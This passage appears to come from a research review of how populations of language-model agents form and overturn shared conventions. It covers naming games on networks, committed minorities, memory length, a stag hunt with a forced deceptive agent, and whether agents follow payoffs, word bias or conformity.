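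The populations also favoured some words over others, even when single agents did not. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) compared each model's first choice, with an empty memory, with the outcome of 1,000 games among 24 agents. Four models had nearly the same first preferences between "her" and "his", yet populations of two of them tended to settle on "her" and populations of the other two on "his". An agent can start out neutral but lean towards one word once its memory holds a mixed record, and repeated play strengthens that lean. In large enough populations, chance no longer affected the outcome, and the same word won every time the agents agreed.

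This lean makes conventions much harder to change in one direction than in the other. In populations of a DeepSeek model, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found that a committed 3 per cent of agents could replace one word with another, while the reverse change took more than 63 per cent. For another pair of words, the population switched with no committed agents, and no number of them could reverse the switch. A committed group can sometimes make a difficult change easier by first moving everyone to a third word, but fewer than one in ten routes through a single intermediate word needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct change.

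### Large populations with fixed neighbours

Passaro and colleagues placed language-model agents on networks. Running a language model for every choice would have cost too much, so they used policies that the 2025 group-size study had extracted from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4. A policy gives the probability of each word for every possible record of up to five interactions, 1,365 records in all. The agents chose between two words, such as "young" and "old", and the researchers tested eleven pairs.

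Populations ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 agents on four kinds of network. In the first, any two agents could meet. In the second, the number of neighbours varied widely. With 10,000 agents, half had four or five neighbours, while hubs had up to 100. In the third, nearly all agents had four or five neighbours and a few had more. In the fourth, the regular network, every agent had exactly four.

GPT-4o, QwQ and Phi-4 agreed fastest in a well-mixed population, where any agent could meet any other, and slowest on the regular network. The largest gap was for QwQ choosing between "she" and "he", which took 12 times as long on the regular network as in the well-mixed population. When each agent had 16 neighbours, no word pair took QwQ more than 1.8 times as long as in the well-mixed population. For Llama, the order was reversed for three word pairs, and the network made no measurable difference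 for three others.

This does not contradict Ellison's finding that local interaction can speed up change, because these agents start with empty memories and have no existing convention to abandon.

To test whether keeping the same neighbours matters, Passaro and colleagues ran a control in which every agent kept its number of neighbours but the computer redrew all the links before each interaction. Agreement usually came sooner, by 14 per cent in the median case and by 45 per cent in the ten slowest. Fixed neighbours seem to help small areas of the network keep one word after the rest of the population has chosen the other.

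In one case fixed neighbours had the opposite effect. When Llama agents chose between "young" and "old" and everyone could meet everyone, populations of 1,000 or more never agreed. On the regular network they agreed in every run at every size, typically within 80 rounds, where a round has as many interactions as there are agents. Every run on the nearly equal network also ended in agreement. When the computer reshuffled the neighbours, no run on either network did.

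A likely reason is that two neighbours who have just matched soon meet again and confirm each other's choice, so areas of agreement can form and grow. When neighbours are reshuffled, all agents keep encountering the same mix of choices. But even with fixed neighbours, only 7 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents reached agreement on the most unequal network, and none did in larger populations. With Llama's other troublesome pair, "more" and "less", agents reached agreement only on the regular network with 1,000 agents, and in just 10 per cent of those runs.

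The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With 100,000 agents, "she" won every run when any two agents could meet, and "he" won every run on the regular network.

### Where the committed agents are

Passaro and colleagues then started populations of 10,000 in full agreement on one word and added committed agents who always said the other word. They defined the critical share as the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. The table gives medians over all models, word pairs and directions of change.

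| Network | Committed agents at hubs | At random | At agents with fewest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most unequal | 3% | 16% | 35% |
| Nearly equal | 6% | 13% | 15% |

Placing committed agents at hubs never worked worse than placing them at random, as the theory of seeds in unequal networks would suggest. This is probably because the computer picks a link at random for each interaction, so an agent with 50 neighbours interacts ten times as often as one with five. On the most unequal network, the best-connected 3 per cent of agents, a random 16 per cent and the least-connected 35 per cent each hold roughly 16 per cent of all link ends. The same calculation gives about 13 per cent for each placement on the nearly equal network. The typical convention therefore seems to fall once ordinary agents interact with committed ones often enough, wherever the committed ones are placed, though individual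 word pairs can depart from this pattern.

The effect of the network itself varied by model. The next table compares the regular network with a well-mixed population when committed agents are placed at random. The favoured word is the one a well-mixed population of that model usually settles on.

| Model | To overturn the favoured word: regular | Well-mixed | To overturn the other word: regular | Well-mixed |
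|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 17% | 5% | 10% |
| Phi-4 | 13% | 29% | 10% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | 42% | 44% | 7% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 24% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Tests in well-mixed populations would therefore make conventions among GPT-4o and Phi-4 agents look safer than they are on a sparse network. For QwQ, this is true only of the less favoured word. Llama's favoured words are safer on the sparse network than in a well-mixed population.

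Some cases were also far from these medians. Llama populations that started on "her" or "short" abandoned the word without any committed agents. Three QwQ conventions survived unless at least 97 per cent of agents were committed to the other word, even when the committed agents were at hubs. One of these conventions was in the choice between "young" and "old", where fewer than 1 per cent were enough for the opposite change.

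All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and they differ so much from one another that they give little basis for guessing how the stronger models of late 2026 would behave.

### Sixteen agents and their memories

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, make every choice, which limited them to small groups. Sixteen agents, each with three fixed neighbours, chose among ten letters, earning 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. The researchers ran 432 games of 1,600 interactions each, using eight networks and letting agents remember their last two, five or ten interactions.

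Four of the networks had short paths between agents and little clustering. The other four, which Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call centralised, had more clustering or longer paths. The table shows how many interactions took place before the number of letters in use settled near its final level.

| Memory | Short paths, little clustering | Centralised |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 interactions | 419 | 926 |
| Last 10 interactions | 615 | 190 |

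A long memory made the centralised networks settle much sooner, but on several letters instead of one. By the end of these games, 89 per cent of interactions were matches, so nearly every agent was coordinating well with its neighbours even though the group remained divided. The theory of cohesive groups allows for this because, at a threshold of one half, a cluster can keep its own letter if each member has at least two of its three neighbours inside the cluster.

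A longer memory left more letters in use on both kinds of network and reduced matching. The reduction was largest on the networks with short paths, where the final match rate fell from 99.6 per cent with a memory of two interactions to 85 per cent with a memory of ten. An agent that remembers ten interactions may still be responding to letters its neighbours have stopped using. Agents that connected otherwise separate parts of a network matched less often than others in the same network, particularly when they had long memories.

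### A stag hunt with unreliable messages

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) studied a stag hunt among four agents running on different language models. Unlike the naming game, the stag hunt has a safe action, hunting hare, which always earns 3. Hunting stag earns each agent 10 if all four do it, but nothing if anyone hunts hare. Before each of five rounds, every agent sends the others one word. In the earlier work that this experiment builds on, adding such messages had raised cooperation from zero to 97 per cent.

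El Mir and colleagues forced one agent to send the message "stag" and then hunt hare every time. Hunting stag could then never succeed, so the other agents' best response, once they understood this, was to hunt hare too. The others chose stag 98 per cent of the time in the first round, 43 per cent in the second and still 38 per cent in the last.

The remaining stag hunters were mostly the same models. In the main set of trials, given the same payoffs and evidence, a Mixtral model and a DeepSeek model always switched permanently to hare, the best response, after the first betrayal. A Qwen model and a Llama model rarely switched. They averaged 0.45 points per round, compared with 2.42 for the two that did. In one recorded explanation, the Qwen model wrote that an agent had repeatedly hunted hare after sending friendly messages, but it chose stag again because the messages were friendly.

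The researchers also limited which messages each agent could see, this time with no forced deviator. In the ring, each agent saw messages from two others. In the star, a central agent saw all messages and the rest saw only the centre's. Payoffs still depended on all four agents, so the networks restricted only communication. The table gives the share of rounds in which all four hunted stag.

| Who saw messages | Agents told about visibility | Agents not told |
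|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues suggest that agents who knew of hidden messages worried about what the unseen players intended. That would resemble the chains of doubt in which players switch only because they expect a mismatch. But the agents told about visibility were also told to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate, and the other agents' prompts left out the number of players. Even when all the agents saw every message (the first row of the table), the wording alone made a difference of 30 percentage points. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the collapse came from knowing about the restriction and how much from the hint that cooperation might be unsafe.

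### Incentives, word bias and imitation

In the theory, a change of action spreads because players get a higher payoff when they match their neighbours. Language-model agents might also converge because they share a bias toward certain words, or because they copy others regardless of the payoff.

There is strong evidence that agents share word preferences. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a naming game with 24 agents and ten names on twelve small open models. Ten of the models formed conventions, and in five of those, all of the first twenty interactions he examined were matches on the first name in the list. When he gave each agent the list in a different order, those five took 75 to 129 interactions to agree, up from 50, the earliest point at which his test could detect agreement. They still converged on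 a common name, so the order of the list explained only part of their agreement.

Bin Tareaf also changed the payoffs to reward mismatches. Agents that followed their incentives should then have avoided each other's names, but he reports that the change did not reverse the formation of conventions. This is the most direct evidence that agreement in these games need not come from the payoff for matching. However, the experiment used small models in a well-mixed population, and larger models may be more sensitive to the rules.

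Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg raised the related objection in 2025 that models may simply reproduce naming-game experiments described in their training data. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answered that their populations favoured particular words even when single agents had no initial preference. Bin Tareaf found that a model's ability to name the experiment from its instructions did not predict how it behaved.

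Mehdizadeh and Hilbert controlled better for word bias by shuffling the list of letters for every choice. In 2,000 trials without memory, first choices were spread almost evenly across the letters. Later choices fitted a rule of best-responding to partners' recent letters better than a rule of repeating whichever letter had earned the agent the most points. Every letter earned the same points for a match, so the best response was always the letter that partners had used most. An agent that ignored the points and copied the majority would make the same choice, so the result doesn't show that the agents were responding to incentives.

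Cascades can arise without any payoff for matching. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) instructed agents to maximise engagement, told them how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post, and asked whether they would share it too. The agents earned no points for agreeing. On networks of 1,000 agents, posts still spread to most of the network once the proportion of agents initially sharing them passed a tipping point.

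Players in the standard model act once a fixed share of their contacts has done so, but these agents' response to a given share depended on how many contacts they had. An agent shared a post at most 1 per cent of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Baumann and Starnini warn against measuring agents in a well-mixed group and assuming they would respond the same way anywhere in a network. The simulations by Passaro and colleagues rely on that assumption. It causes no problem within their game, where agents see only a record of past words, but agents that can see how many neighbours they have might choose differently.

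Two other studies found patterns familiar from coordination games when agents were adopting beliefs or opinions. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found that the probability of adopting a claim rose in an S-shaped curve with the number of peers who endorsed it, and that claims spread further on clustered networks than on random ones. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) fits agents' choices with two parameters, one for the pull of the majority and one for built-in bias, and the fitted curve has the same shape as the log-linear choice rule. An S-shaped response or a tipping point is therefore not enough to show that agents are responding to payoffs.

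No published experiment appears to have run the most direct test, which would pay agents for matching several fixed neighbours at once. The closest is *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), where agents on a network earn the sum of their payoffs from all neighbours and a share of the agents choose at random. But its game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent earns 10 from a green neighbour by choosing brown and 7 by choosing green, and earns nothing from a brown neighbour either way, so it has no incentive to match.

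An agent in the file-format game might be following its payoffs, copying the majority of its neighbours, or choosing the format whose name it prefers. With seven neighbours, an agent that follows its payoffs would switch to the new format once three of them had, while one that copies the majority would wait for a fourth. Swapping the names of the two formats would show whether the agent was choosing by name.
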